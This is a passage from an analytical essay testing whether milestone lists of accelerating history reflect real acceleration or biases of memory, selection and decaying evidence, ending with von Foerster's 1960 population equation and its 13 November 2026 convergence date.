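| Students' events of the last 1,000 years | Last 300 years | 30% | 83% | 60% |
| Years in Wikipedia's national histories, 1000–2016 | Since 1800 | 21% | 78% | 60–80% |
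| Students' events from all of history (taken as 5,000 years) | Since 1900 | 2% | 55% | 72% |

All three results are weighted heavily toward the present, but only the Wikipedia figures agree with 1/age. Even that agreement is loose, because a single percentage can't determine the shape of a curve. If the 1/age calculation starts at ten years instead of one, its prediction for Wikipedia drops to 67 per cent, which also fits the figures.

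The first group of students named more old events than they would have if each doubling of age had received the same share of answers. A power law that puts 60 per cent of events in the last 300 years has an exponent of 0.58, so forgetting in these answers was probably no steeper than that. The students surveyed by Liu and colleagues named fewer old events than an equal share would give. Each doubling of age received about 11 per cent of their answers in the last century, about 7 per cent in the nineteenth century and less than 5 per cent before that.

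The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Someone asked to name the events of a millennium will probably try to cover the whole period, much as someone compiling a milestone list tries to cover everything since the Big Bang. If so, the lists reflect the task as well as memory.

Schooling isn't the main reason the students favoured recent events. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the top ten in nine of the 12 countries, though they were too recent to have reached most school textbooks. In East Timor, where war had repeatedly interrupted the students' education, 96 per cent of answers came from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Liu and colleagues chose China and India partly for the age of their civilisations, but the two countries' combined top tens included only three events from before 1900: the Industrial Revolution, colonisation and the Opium War.

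In an earlier survey by the same group, from the 1990s, the French Revolution ranked in the top ten in eight countries, compared with only three in the later survey. The later survey covered a different set of 12 countries, so the drop may reflect forgetting, or it may only mean that Hungarians and Indonesians learn different history from the people in the first group. *Content analysis of living historical memory around the world* (Choi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of survey to 39 societies. It covers living historical memory, which ordinary people pass on in conversation, so its results bear on recent decades more than on millennia.

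People in these surveys also name different kinds of events from those in milestone lists. Across the 12 countries, three quarters of the answers concerned politics or war, and the Second World War came first in ten. The Industrial Revolution and the Moon landing were among the few events that Schmidhuber or Modis might also have listed.

The Wikipedia data have their own distortions. Samoilenko and colleagues counted only years written as four digits, which misses phrases such as "the twelfth century" and makes the distant past look emptier. But about a quarter of the apparent dates from the eleventh century were other numbers, such as heights, which makes that century look fuller. Coverage also depends on identity and on the editors' interests. For example, coverage of Mongolia's history concentrates on its thirteenth-century empire, and coverage of countries outside Europe tends to rise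 when Europeans arrive.

The 30 editions nevertheless agree closely. On a scale from zero (identical timelines) to one (no overlap), two editions typically differed by 0.06 to 0.16, depending on the country. As with Modis's and Panov's lists, the agreement could reflect history itself or habits the writers share.

Comparing Wikidata, Wikipedia's database of structured facts, with other databases built from Wikipedia gives some evidence that writers contribute to the lean toward recent times. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on gaps in Wikidata, found only one study of its bias toward recent times. That study reported that birth dates in the databases built from Wikipedia lean more toward the present than those in Wikidata. Both describe the same past, so at least the difference between them must come from how people chose and recorded the entries.

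### Presidents

Testing Americans' memory of their presidents avoids the main problem with these surveys, because the number of presidents in each period is known. If people recall recent presidents more easily, it can't be because there were more of them.

Roediger and DeSoto's *Forgetting the presidents* reports tests from 1974, 1991 and 2009 in which a total of 415 undergraduates recalled as many presidents as they could and put them in order. In each year, recall fell roughly in a straight line going back through the eight or nine presidents before the one in office. A test of 497 adults in 2014 gave a similar result. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Teddy Who?*, the curve had the same shape in all three student tests, although the most recent presidents were different each time. The pattern moved forward in time with each group of students, as the memory account predicts for lists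 compiled at different dates.

The shape of the curve is a separate question. Scientific American's *The Power of Collective Memory* gives the figures for Lyndon Johnson, who left office in January 1969. The table's 1/age column starts from the students' actual recall in 1974.

| Year of test | Years since Johnson left office | Students who recalled him | 1/age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 5 | 97% | 97% |
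| 1991 | 22 | 71% | 22% |
| 2009 | 40 | 42% | 12% |

In the first 17 years, recall of Johnson fell much more slowly than the 1/age rule predicts. From 1991 to 2009, it fell by 41 per cent, close to the predicted 45 per cent. But a straight line fits both periods, since recall fell by about one and a half percentage points a year throughout. Later tests could show which fits better, because the straight line reaches zero in about 2035, when the 1/age rule, starting from the 2009 figure, would still put recall at 25 per cent.

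*Remembering the Presidents* (DeSoto and Roediger, 2019) found that students best remember the first few US presidents, the most recent ones, and Lincoln and his immediate successors. They rarely forget George Washington. Recall over two centuries therefore doesn't fall steadily with time. If people who compile event lists also favour the first of a series, they will keep more old events than they would if recall fell as 1/age, which would make the lists less crowded toward the present.

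DeSoto and Roediger also found that people recognise presidents more accurately than they recall them. This limits how far recall tests apply to milestone lists, because Modis and Panov worked from books and could recognise events there that they had forgotten. The forgetting that matters most for their lists is therefore the loss of events from the published record.

### Years in print and the fading of fame

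*Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Michel, Shen and colleagues, 2011) traced how often books mention each year from 1875 to 1975. It followed the same year through later books. The events of 1951, for example, were fixed once that year ended, so growth in the number of events doesn't distort the result as directly as it does in a survey.

Mentions of a year peak around the year itself and then fade. Mentions of "1951" stayed high for three years and then halved over the next fifteen, according to a passage quoted by Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking. Harvard University (2010) reports that mentions of "1880" took 32 years to fall to half their peak, while mentions of "1973" took only ten.

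A strict 1/age rule would halve the mentions between the first year and the second, and again by the fourth. The actual decline is much slower at first and is closer to 1/(age + c), which falls to half its initial value when the age reaches c. For mentions of 1880, c would be about 32 years, and for mentions of 1973, about ten.

With a c of 34, this rule would make Schmidhuber's 2006 list converge in 2040. Values of about that size occur in the book data, though the more recent half-life of ten years would put his convergence date in about 2016. The data don't confirm the rest of the curve, because an exponential decline with a half-life of 32 years would also have halved mentions by 1912. By 1980, however, it would have left 11 per cent of the original mentions, compared with 24 per cent under the modified rule.

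The shrinking half-life is a further problem for the memory account, which assumes that people forget events of every period according to one fixed rule. If people now stop mentioning recent years in books sooner than their great-grandparents did, forgetting depends on when an event happened as well as on its age. Attention may also have shifted away from the past merely because the amount of new material has grown. Books mention years for many reasons, and a mention of "1880" may only be someone's year of birth.

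A two-stage model by Candia and colleagues (2019) separates the fast and slow parts of this kind of decline. An event or a work first lives in communicative memory, which people maintain by talking about it. Some of that attention passes into cultural memory, which depends on records, and the rest disappears. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020), which uses the same model, calls the rate of loss from conversation p, the rate of transfer into records r, and the rate of loss from records q. Total attention after t years is then a sum of two exponentials,

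S(t) = C₁e^(−(p + r)t) + C₂e^(−qt).

Candia and colleagues tested the model on citations of physics papers and patents, and on online attention to songs, films and athletes. They compared papers that had the same number of citations so far, which comes close to comparing equally important events, as the memory account requires. The model fit the data better than a single exponential or a log-normal curve. Songs stayed in communicative memory for about six years and athletes for 20 to 30. The researchers followed the papers and patents over time, but measured attention to songs, films and athletes at a single date, when the oldest works were about 80 years old.

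A good fit for two exponentials over a few decades doesn't rule out 1/age, because the two can look almost the same. For example, the invented curve

0.85e^(−0.38t) + 0.10e^(−0.035t)

stays within 11 per cent of 1/t from 2 years to 40. After 100 years it is only about a third of 1/t, and after 200 years it is less than a fiftieth. Eventually any sum of exponentials falls far faster than 1/age. If attention to records halved every 50 years, an event 1,000 years old would get about 1/260,000 as much attention as an equally important one 100 years old. Under 1/age it would get a tenth as much. The exponential figure is hard to believe, given how much people still write about the Crusades, so the model probably can't describe memory over a millennium. That doesn't make 1/age correct at those ages either.

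Over shorter periods, the decline can be steeper than 1/age and then stop. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) traces mentions of 2,362 people for 400 days after their deaths. Attention consisted of a constant level plus a burst that faded as a power law, with an exponent of 1.34 in the news and 1.54 on Twitter. In both, the constant part exceeded the burst within 18 days. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) likewise needs two phases to describe daily views of Wikipedia pages. The memory account requires events to keep fading, so it would fail if the constant level lasted for centuries, but 400 days is far too short to show whether the level lasts that long.

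### Thousands of years

Researchers can't extend these studies to ancient history just by collecting data for longer, because old events age so slowly in proportion to their age. The first edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* was begun in 1768, and the last printed edition came out in 2010. Over that time the fall of Constantinople in 1453 went from 315 to 557 years old, so under 1/age its share of the coverage should have dropped by 43 per cent. The Battle of Marathon, fought in 490 BCE, went from 2,257 to 2,499 years old, so its share should have dropped by only 10 per cent, which a change of editor could easily hide.

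Older sources would sharpen the comparison. Eusebius, a bishop in Roman Palestine, compiled a chronicle of world history in the early fourth century, about 800 years after Marathon. The battle is now roughly three times as old as it was then, so modern chronicles of similar scope should give it about a third of the share he did. But Eusebius wanted to align Greek and Near Eastern history with the Bible, and modern authors have other aims. A fair test would need many chronicles from each period, with events chosen without looking at which ones later authors kept.

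For events before writing, which include 13 of the 20 milestones on Panov's list, changes in coverage over time cannot show how societies' memory of them has changed. For example, people know far more about the extinction of the dinosaurs now than they did in 1800, so a change in its coverage since then would mostly reflect scientific discoveries.

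## Whether a list of events can show real acceleration

Milestones on a list can cluster near the present even if nobody has forgotten anything. Whoever makes the list has to choose the entries, date them from surviving evidence and decide how to graph them. Each of these steps can make a steady rate of events look like acceleration.

### The odds of a chance match

Schmidhuber gives each milestone a margin of about 10 per cent of its distance from 2040. That sounds strict, but each mark on his scale is half as far away as the one before, so the margins fill a good part of the space between marks. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving has the same length, the window around one mark covers

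log₂(1.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.29

of a halving. A date chosen at random along the scale therefore has a 29 per cent chance of landing in a window. Choosing at random along the calendar barely changes this, because the windows contain 30 per cent of the years between any two neighbouring marks.

An author usually has several developments to choose from. If five unrelated candidates each have a 29 per cent chance of fitting, the chance that at least one fits is 82 per cent (1 − 0.71⁵). The table extends this calculation to the eleven marks that were in the past when Schmidhuber compiled his 2006 list.

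| Candidates per mark | Chance that one mark finds a match | Chance that all eleven do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | about 1 in 800,000 |
| 3 | 64% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 82% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 69% |

A full set of matches would be likely with ten candidates per mark but astonishing with only one. Real candidates aren't independent, since developments often cluster, and five from the same generation raise the chance of a match little more than one does. Ten are also easy to find for 1400 or 1880 but not for 18,400 BCE, where Schmidhuber had only the bow and arrow. A match there would have been stronger evidence than all the recent ones, which makes the doubt about the bow's date more damaging.

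In his later series, which uses quarters instead of halves, each window covers only 14 per cent of the space between marks. That space is twice as long on the logarithmic scale as in the halving series, so it should hold about twice as many candidates. Ten candidates would produce a match 79 per cent of the time, nearly as often as five do on the halving scale.

### One entry or three

An author also decides how many events to combine in one entry. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that Kurzweil's graph, *Countdown to Singularity*, has a single entry for the telephone, electricity and radio. Bell patented the telephone in 1876, Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, and Marconi sent a radio signal across the Atlantic in 1901. If these are separate entries and Zuse's computer of 1941 comes next, the intervals grow from 6 to 19 to 40 years. If they are one entry dated 1882, the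 intervals shrink from 59 years between that entry and Zuse's computer to about 35 years between his computer and the personal computer.

A merged entry is also easier to match to a target date. The years from 1876 to 1901 span about 0.24 of a halving, measured back from 2040. If any of those years can count as the entry's date, the chance that it overlaps one of Schmidhuber's windows rises from 29 to 53 per cent.

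Splitting recent entries and merging old ones can therefore make events appear to accelerate even if every date is correct. A fixed rule would prevent this, such as merging two developments only if they are less than ten years apart, however old they are. Modis's bins instead widen toward the past, so older developments can be merged across longer gaps.

### A straight line from even spacing

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows how a list maker could produce Kurzweil's line unintentionally. To cover billions of years and still include recent events, the list maker needs a timeline that zooms in toward the present. List makers usually choose a logarithmic timeline and then spread the events evenly along it.

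If events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each event's age is a constant fraction q of the previous event's age. The interval after each event is then (1 − q) times that event's age, which again gives a line of slope one on a log-log plot. This follows from the spacing of the listed events alone, so it holds whether important events became more frequent, less frequent or neither.

The post's author checked the proportionality against Modis's milestones on ordinary axes and got an R² of 0.7, which he or she found surprisingly good for such rough data. But real convergence on a date near the present would produce the same proportionality, so the fit can't show whether the pattern comes from the list maker or from history. The author found even spacing more plausible than a mysterious law of complexity, but also suspected that population growth had caused most of the acceleration in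 historical times.

*A Cute Gimmick* notes that log-log plots make a good fit easy to get. Even a random list of dates can produce a high R². Suppose an author picks 20 dates at random, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between four billion years ago and ten years ago. The interval after an event could be almost any fraction of the event's age, yet a log-log plot of interval against age would typically have an R² of about 0.97.

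Panov's list is too regular to be the result of random scatter or random recall. Each interval is between 38 and 80 per cent of the age of the event that opens it. Either the milestones really are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, or Panov chose them with a geometric progression in mind.

### Kurzweil's answer to his critics

The biologist PZ Myers objected to the early part of Kurzweil's graph, which counts mammals, primates and humans as separate innovations. In a passage quoted in *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), he pointed out that "we can find similar taxonomic divisions in the cow lineage" and asked whether cows had been heading for the Singularity too. The intervals in that lineage also shrink, with even-toed hoofed mammals appearing about 55 million years ago, the family of cattle and antelopes about 20 million years ago, and domestic cattle about 10,500 years ago.

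The branchings of the human line needn't have come any faster than those of other mammals, even though, as Kurzweil could reply, only that line led to computers. That makes the line interesting, but nobody could have picked it out before it produced them. His pooled lists don't solve this problem if their compilers also followed the line that led to themselves. The source notes for the graph, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite geological papers on the earliest traces of life, which can support a date but not the choice of which events to include.

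Kevin Drum, a political blogger who agreed with Kurzweil about the future of AI, noticed that Kurzweil's graph stopped about 30 years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. This absurd result comes from the horizontal axis, a logarithmic scale of age on which the present is infinitely far away. The line can therefore be extended indefinitely, and it predicts that an event a month old will be followed by another within weeks, and an event a day old within hours.

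Kelly discussed Drum's extended graph in his essay on The Technium. He wrote that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the graph in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening in 1800, and that a graph drawn when cities first appeared would have shown it happening then.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that an author may extend a straight line into the future only if the time axis is linear, and only after checking that the trend won't level off. He also compared his Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer can see little beyond it. He wrote that the log-log graphs were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past.

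Kurzweil is right that an axis showing years before the present has no room for the future, but this is only because of where the count starts. Korotayev counts the years before a convergence date instead, so his line can continue until that date. If nobody may extend the line, as Kurzweil's defence implies, it can't support a forecast. Even the more modest claim that events have accelerated so far is insecure, since entries spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline produce the same line.

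Kelly overstates his case too. He says any log-log graph will show a singularity at time zero, but events at regular intervals would give a level line. His Franklin example assumes the list of 1800 would have looked like the modern one, only shifted back in time. If Schmidhuber's series were real, Franklin would have known its milestones of 760, 1400 and 1720, and the formula for three dates would have given him 2040, not 1800. Old lists could show whether a list maker of his time would have chosen those milestones.

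In a reply to a reader of the reissued essay, Kelly accepted that he had conflated two ideas. He wrote that a sudden change in how society works could come any day, long before the singularity. His argument about graphs can't rule out such a change.

Kurzweil pointed to a different chart as showing a trend that could validly be extended. It plots how long communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use. This avoids having to decide which events changed history, but the chart is biased because it leaves out slow recent technologies that haven't finished spreading. A technology introduced in 1990 could appear on a chart from 2005 only if it had reached mass use within 15 years, whereas the telephone could have taken more than a century and still appeared. A fair chart would include the slow recent technologies, or compare only technologies that reached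 mass use within the same number of years.

### Fifteen lists from one generation

Pooling lists helps only as far as their errors are independent. If n lists have biases of the same size, and any two of those biases have a correlation of r, the lists are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. With a correlation of one half, Kurzweil's 15 lists would be worth 1.9. However many lists he added, the total would stay below 1/r, which is two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but people who went to school in the same century and consulted the same reference books probably don't have a correlation near zero.

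At least one of the 15 lists isn't independent of the others. Modis complained that Kurzweil had included a set of milestones that Modis had made by averaging 13 of the other lists.

The agreement between Modis and Panov is harder to dismiss because they cited no source in common, but they could still have shared the standard division of the past. Geologists divide the last 539 million years into three eras of about 287, 186 and 66 million years. They also recognise shorter units within the latest era, and the current one, the Holocene, began less than 12,000 years ago. They place these boundaries where rocks and fossils change, and they can make finer distinctions in young rocks because these are usually better preserved. Historians divide the human past in a similar way, into a Stone Age, a few ancient civilisations and then single centuries.

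Comparing bibliographies can't detect a scheme that authors inherit in this way, but comparing lists from different centuries might.

### When the evidence itself decays

Floods, erosion and later building destroy archaeological sites, so old ones are scarcer than young ones even if people built the same number in every period. Todd Surovell and colleagues (2009), in *Correcting temporal frequency distributions for taphonomic bias*, estimated the loss from volcanoes. They compared radiocarbon-dated volcanic deposits on land with the eruptions recorded in a Greenland ice core, which doesn't suffer from the same erosion. Their curve for deposits that survive to age t falls in proportion to

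(t + 2,176)^−1.39.

By this curve, a deposit 1,000 years old is 59 per cent as likely to survive as a new one. At 10,000 years the figure is 9 per cent, and at 40,000 years it is 1.6 per cent. Archaeologists correct a count of sites by dividing it by the chance of survival. If a region has 65 known sites from 1,000 years ago and ten from 10,000 years ago, both corrected counts are 110, and the apparent growth disappears.

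This loss is steep enough to matter for the memory account, unlike the forgetting psychologists have measured in individuals. Beyond about 5,500 years, the curve falls faster than 1/age. Between 10,000 and 40,000 years, for example, it falls by a factor of more than five, while 1/age falls by a factor of four.

But a milestone stays on the list if evidence of it survives at even one site. If an invention was in use at 100 places and each had a 1.6 per cent chance of surviving, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one would survive. Something as widespread as farming therefore stays on the list. Inventions that were rare, or made of wood, hide or fibre, are more likely to be missing. The loss of sites also makes some inventions look younger than they are, because their earliest examples were few. The correction covers only the last 40,000 years, and it is a global average that may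 be wrong for a dry cave or a flood plain.

Palaeontologists have a related problem, which David Raup named the "pull of the Recent" in 1979. They know living animals far better than extinct ones. If a genus is alive today and left one fossil ten million years ago, they can count it as present throughout the time between, but they can count an extinct genus with one fossil only at the date of that fossil. The number of genera therefore appears to rise toward the present.

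Even a bias that must exist in principle can be small, so the size of this effect needs measuring in each case. Some researchers had attributed up to half of the apparent rise in marine genera over the past 66 million years to it. David Jablonski and colleagues (2003), in *The Impact of the Pull of the Recent on the History of Marine Diversity*, checked living bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. Of 958 living genera and subgenera with a fossil record, 906 also appeared as fossils from the last few million years, so palaeontologists would have known from fossils alone that they had survived until recently. The effect explained only about 5 per cent of the rise in bivalves.

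### Fast over a year, slow over a million

Even a complete record can make recent change look faster if people measure recent change over shorter spans. In *Sediment Accumulation Rates and the Completeness of Stratigraphic Sections*, Peter Sadler (1981) compiled nearly 25,000 rates of sediment accumulation and found that the average rate fell as the span lengthened. Sediment arrives in bursts, such as during floods, and between them nothing settles or erosion removes what had settled. A measurement over a day can fall within a flood, while one over a million years includes all the gaps.

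Philip Gingerich (1983), in *Rates of Evolution*, compared 521 rates of change in the bodies of animals, from laboratory experiments to fossils, and also found that rates measured over longer spans were lower. This is partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a trait drifts at random, its typical net change grows with the square root of time, so a span 100 times as long gives a rate one tenth as high, even though the trait evolves in the same way throughout.

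In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (2024), Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu attribute more of the apparent speed-up over short time spans to error. If errors alone make two batches of pots appear to differ in size by 5 per cent, the pots seem to change by 0.5 per cent a year when the batches are ten years apart, but by 0.005 per cent a year when they are 1,000 years apart. Dividing a fixed error by a varying time span gives a hyperbola. When O'Meara and Beaulieu shuffled the amounts of change among the time spans in real biological data, they got nearly the same curves as from the unshuffled data.

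Charles Perreault (2012) applied this to human technology in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*. He took measurements of artefacts from archaeological sequences, divided the proportional change between two measurements by the time between them, and compared the resulting rates with those for animal bodies. The artefacts also seemed to change faster over shorter spans. Archaeologists can usually date recent material more finely, so recent rates tend to cover less time. Perreault concluded that this explains why cultural change appears faster in recent periods.

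After the correction, technology still changed faster than animals did over spans of equal length, even when Perreault allowed for how long each species takes to reproduce. His study therefore supports the claim that culture changes faster than biology, but not that cultural change has accelerated. It also provides little evidence about milestones, because the dimensions of pots could change at a steady pace while people invented new kinds of object more and more often.

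Milestone lists are especially prone to this problem because their authors never compare equal spans. The earliest of Korotayev's event rates for Panov's list covers 2.5 billion years, and the latest covers 41 years. Each rate is one event divided by an interval, so it can rise only because the author has placed the entries closer together. Counting events in equal windows, such as every century since 1000, would remove the difference in span, but it would also reduce most of the famous graphs to a few points, because their other points fall before the first window.

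### Tests that could separate the explanations

To make a convincing list, the compiler would have to set the rules before choosing any entries. The rules would cover what qualifies, for example a technology that at least a tenth of humanity came to use, and when two developments count as one. People with no stake in the result could then apply them to a large pool of candidates. Analysts would fit a trend to the dates only at the end, and publish the result even if the intervals were irregular. This would stop the compiler from adjusting the list to fit the pattern, though it wouldn't restore lost evidence.

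Another safeguard is to try the method on something that hasn't accelerated, such as volcanic activity. In *Volcanoes of the World* (1994), Tom Simkin and Lee Siebert of the Smithsonian Institution showed that the number of volcanoes reported active each year has climbed over the past few centuries, with dips during both world wars, when people were occupied with other news. The number of large eruptions, which are hard to miss, stayed roughly steady, so better reporting had created most of the trend. Someone could ask historians and geologists to list the most important eruptions since the Earth formed, and see whether the intervals between them also shrink by half.

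Simulated histories would show how often the familiar graph appears by accident. A researcher could generate thousands of histories in which important events arrive at a steady rate, and others in which the rate rises exponentially or hyperbolically. The researcher would then remove events as decay and forgetting would, merge the remainder by a fixed rule, and fit Korotayev's equation to each result. If steady histories often produce an exponent near one and an R² above 0.99, those figures are not evidence of acceleration. The random list with an R² of 0.97 is a very simple version of this exercise, and it already makes a high R² much weaker evidence.

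Old lists offer the most direct evidence, because they were compiled before the computer and the Web existed. The 1908 edition of Ludwig Darmstaedter's handbook of the history of science and technology lists thousands of discoveries and inventions in chronological order. With so many entries, a reader can count them by period instead of arguing over each one. The table shows how the entries from 1748 to 1898 would divide under four simple assumptions. It leaves out the last ten years because Darmstaedter may not yet have known what mattered in them.

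| Period | Age in 1908 | Steady rate, recall falls as 1/age | Steady rate, full recall | Rate doubles every 50 years, full recall | Convergence in 2040, full recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1748–1828 | 80–160 | 25% | 53% | 29% | 44% |
| 1828–1868 | 40–80 | 25% | 27% | 32% | 29% |
| 1868–1888 | 20–40 | 25% | 13% | 24% | 17% |
| 1888–1898 | 10–20 | 25% | 7% | 15% | 9% |

If recall alone shaped the handbook, its last ten years would hold as many entries as its first eighty. If events were converging on 2040, the last ten years would hold about a fifth as many. But equal numbers wouldn't prove the memory account, because research did expand in the nineteenth century, and a fast enough expansion would also give the last decade that many entries.

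The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin used Darmstaedter's handbook in *Social and Cultural Dynamics* (1937) to count discoveries and inventions by century, and found far more in the nineteenth than in any earlier century. The count doesn't show whether discovery sped up or the handbook favored recent events, because the nineteenth century was both the period of fastest industrial growth and the one closest to when the handbook was compiled.

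Comparing the 1908 handbook with a later chronology, such as Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans's *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), could separate the two explanations. For each book, one could divide the number of entries for 1868–1888 by the number for 1828–1868. The true number of inventions in each period is the same for both books, so it cancels out when the two ratios are compared. Measured from their midpoints, the later period was half as old as the earlier one in 1908 and about four-fifths as old in 2004. Under the 1/age rule, the ratio should therefore be about 38 per cent lower in the 2004 book.

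This works only if the books use similar standards. Darmstaedter wrote in Berlin and may have favoured German chemistry, and a modern editor may care more about electricity than dyes. Repeating the count within single fields, such as astronomy or medicine, would reduce the problem. If the ratios then stayed the same, most of the crowding Darmstaedter recorded before 1908 would have to come from a real increase in invention.

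## World population and the forecast for 13 November 2026

World population is a useful check on milestone lists because nobody has to decide which events were important. Each person counts equally, whether they lived in 1400 or 2000. If population grew along the same kind of curve as the lists, then something real accelerated, even if memory also distorted the lists. Population also had its own convergence date, which has now passed.

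### The 1960 equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) started from the usual model of animal populations, such as fruit flies in milk bottles. As the flies multiply, they compete for food, each fly contributes less growth, and the population levels off along an S-curve. The researchers argued that people might be different because they can communicate and form coalitions. If everyone cooperated closely enough, humanity would be like a single player in a game against nature, and each extra person could make that player stronger.

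They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, N:

growth rate = aN^(1/k),

where a and k are constants. The yearly increase in population is this rate multiplied by N, so dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k). The solution is

N = K / (T − t)^k,

where K is a constant that depends on a and k, and T is the convergence date. When k is one, this is an ordinary hyperbola, and a population twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate.

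Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out figures that seemed to be copied from one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. The fit put the convergence date at 2026.87, which corresponds to 13 November 2026, but the margin of 5.5 years either way was too wide to identify a particular day. 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* reports a suspicion that the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke.

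Because k is so close to one, each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before the convergence date. Each interval in a list of doublings would therefore be about half the one before, as in Schmidhuber's list of milestones, but the entries in the list of doublings follow from a fixed rule.

### Thirty good years

The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates of what actually happened.

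| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Equation ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.94 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.12 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 |

For three decades the equation slightly underestimated world population. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that demographers had written to *Science* to call it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". It nevertheless did better than many of their own projections. The bibliography of Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the equation's forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. Population fell below the forecast at about that time.

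The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK, when the equation required only 1.55 per cent. By 1974 the population was about 14 per cent above the curve. From then until 1987 it grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year, while the equation required 2.1 per cent, so the gap began to shrink. It took another two decades to close. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the equation was working until the mid-1990s, some 30 years after the growth rate stopped rising.

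The break is clearer in the population doublings. Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) dates the first billion to around 1800, the second to 1927, the fourth to 1974 and the eighth to 2022, so the doublings took about 127, 47 and 48 years. Applied to the first three dates, the formula for three events gives a convergence date of about 2002 and a date of 1991 for the eighth billion. The population reached eight billion 31 years later than that, and the ratio of each interval to the previous one rose from 0.37 to about one.

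### Why growth slowed

Population grew so fast mainly because fewer children died, as the demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science. Better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs kept more of them alive. A death rate can't fall below zero, so this kind of growth has a limit. Once that limit is reached, growth can speed up only if women have more children.

The equation soon predicts faster growth than is biologically possible. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, population would grow by about 25 per cent a year. The equation gives a higher rate than that from the end of 2022. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev says in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* that limits on fertility meant hyperbolic growth could never have worked as a long-term forecast.

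Growth stopped accelerating long before it reached that ceiling, because people chose to have fewer children. Women gained education, paid work and contraception, and families in cities had less use for children's labour. In Mexico, for example, a woman could expect to have about seven children in 1970 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*.

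Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed something similar, a "peoplo-stat" that would work like a thermostat and cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The world birth rate is now slightly below that. Ediev remarks that people turned out to have the mechanism built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children. The paper probably had little to do with the decline. The population growth rate peaked only three years after publication, and Spears thinks birth rates would have fallen even without later coercive measures such as China's one-child policy.

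### As the date passed

The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in an essay for *Science* in October 2026. As Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports, he thinks the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster wrongly treated the demographic conditions of his own time as permanent. To show how easy this mistake is to make, Birchenall imagines an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolates from Neolithic growth and expects the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

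He then makes the opposite mistake on purpose. If Japan's natural decrease of 0.77 per cent a year applied everywhere, he writes, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (At that rate, about two million people would still be alive then, but he means the date as a joke.) He extends the warning to forecasts of technology and AI, where he thinks current progress may be real and important but won't necessarily accelerate forever.

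Birchenall's warning also applies to the slowdown. RIKEN's *Universal patterns govern global fertility decline* (2026) reports that Kenji Itao examined 200 years of data from 237 countries and territories and concluded that universal mathematical laws describe how fertility falls as societies develop. These laws may well describe the past two centuries accurately, but the 1960 equation also described the past well, at least for the most recent three centuries.

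The Complexity Science Hub in Vienna marked the day with its *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*. The programme ranged from the mathematics of singularities to "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that many attendees laughed at the forecast but also argued seriously about whether warnings prevent disasters. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer did lead governments to act, but they came with measured damage and a specific remedy, which a fitted curve doesn't provide.

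Ediev judged the equation less harshly than Birchenall did. He suggested that its long agreement with the data might reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge, like the one Korotayev proposes. Economists had modeled this feedback long before.

### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer published the best-known version in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model assumes that the amount of land is fixed. With technology at level A, output per person is

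y = A / N^(1 − α),

where α is a constant between zero and one. Better technology raises output per person, and crowding lowers it.

Kremer then adds the assumption, made famous by Thomas Malthus, that whenever output per person rises above subsistence, the population grows until output per person falls back to that level. If subsistence is a constant, N^(1 − α) has to stay proportional to A, so technology alone determines how many people the land supports. With α at two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people.

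The last assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone can use it, because one farmer's use of a better plough design doesn't stop another from using it too. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate of gN, where g is a constant. Putting these together gives

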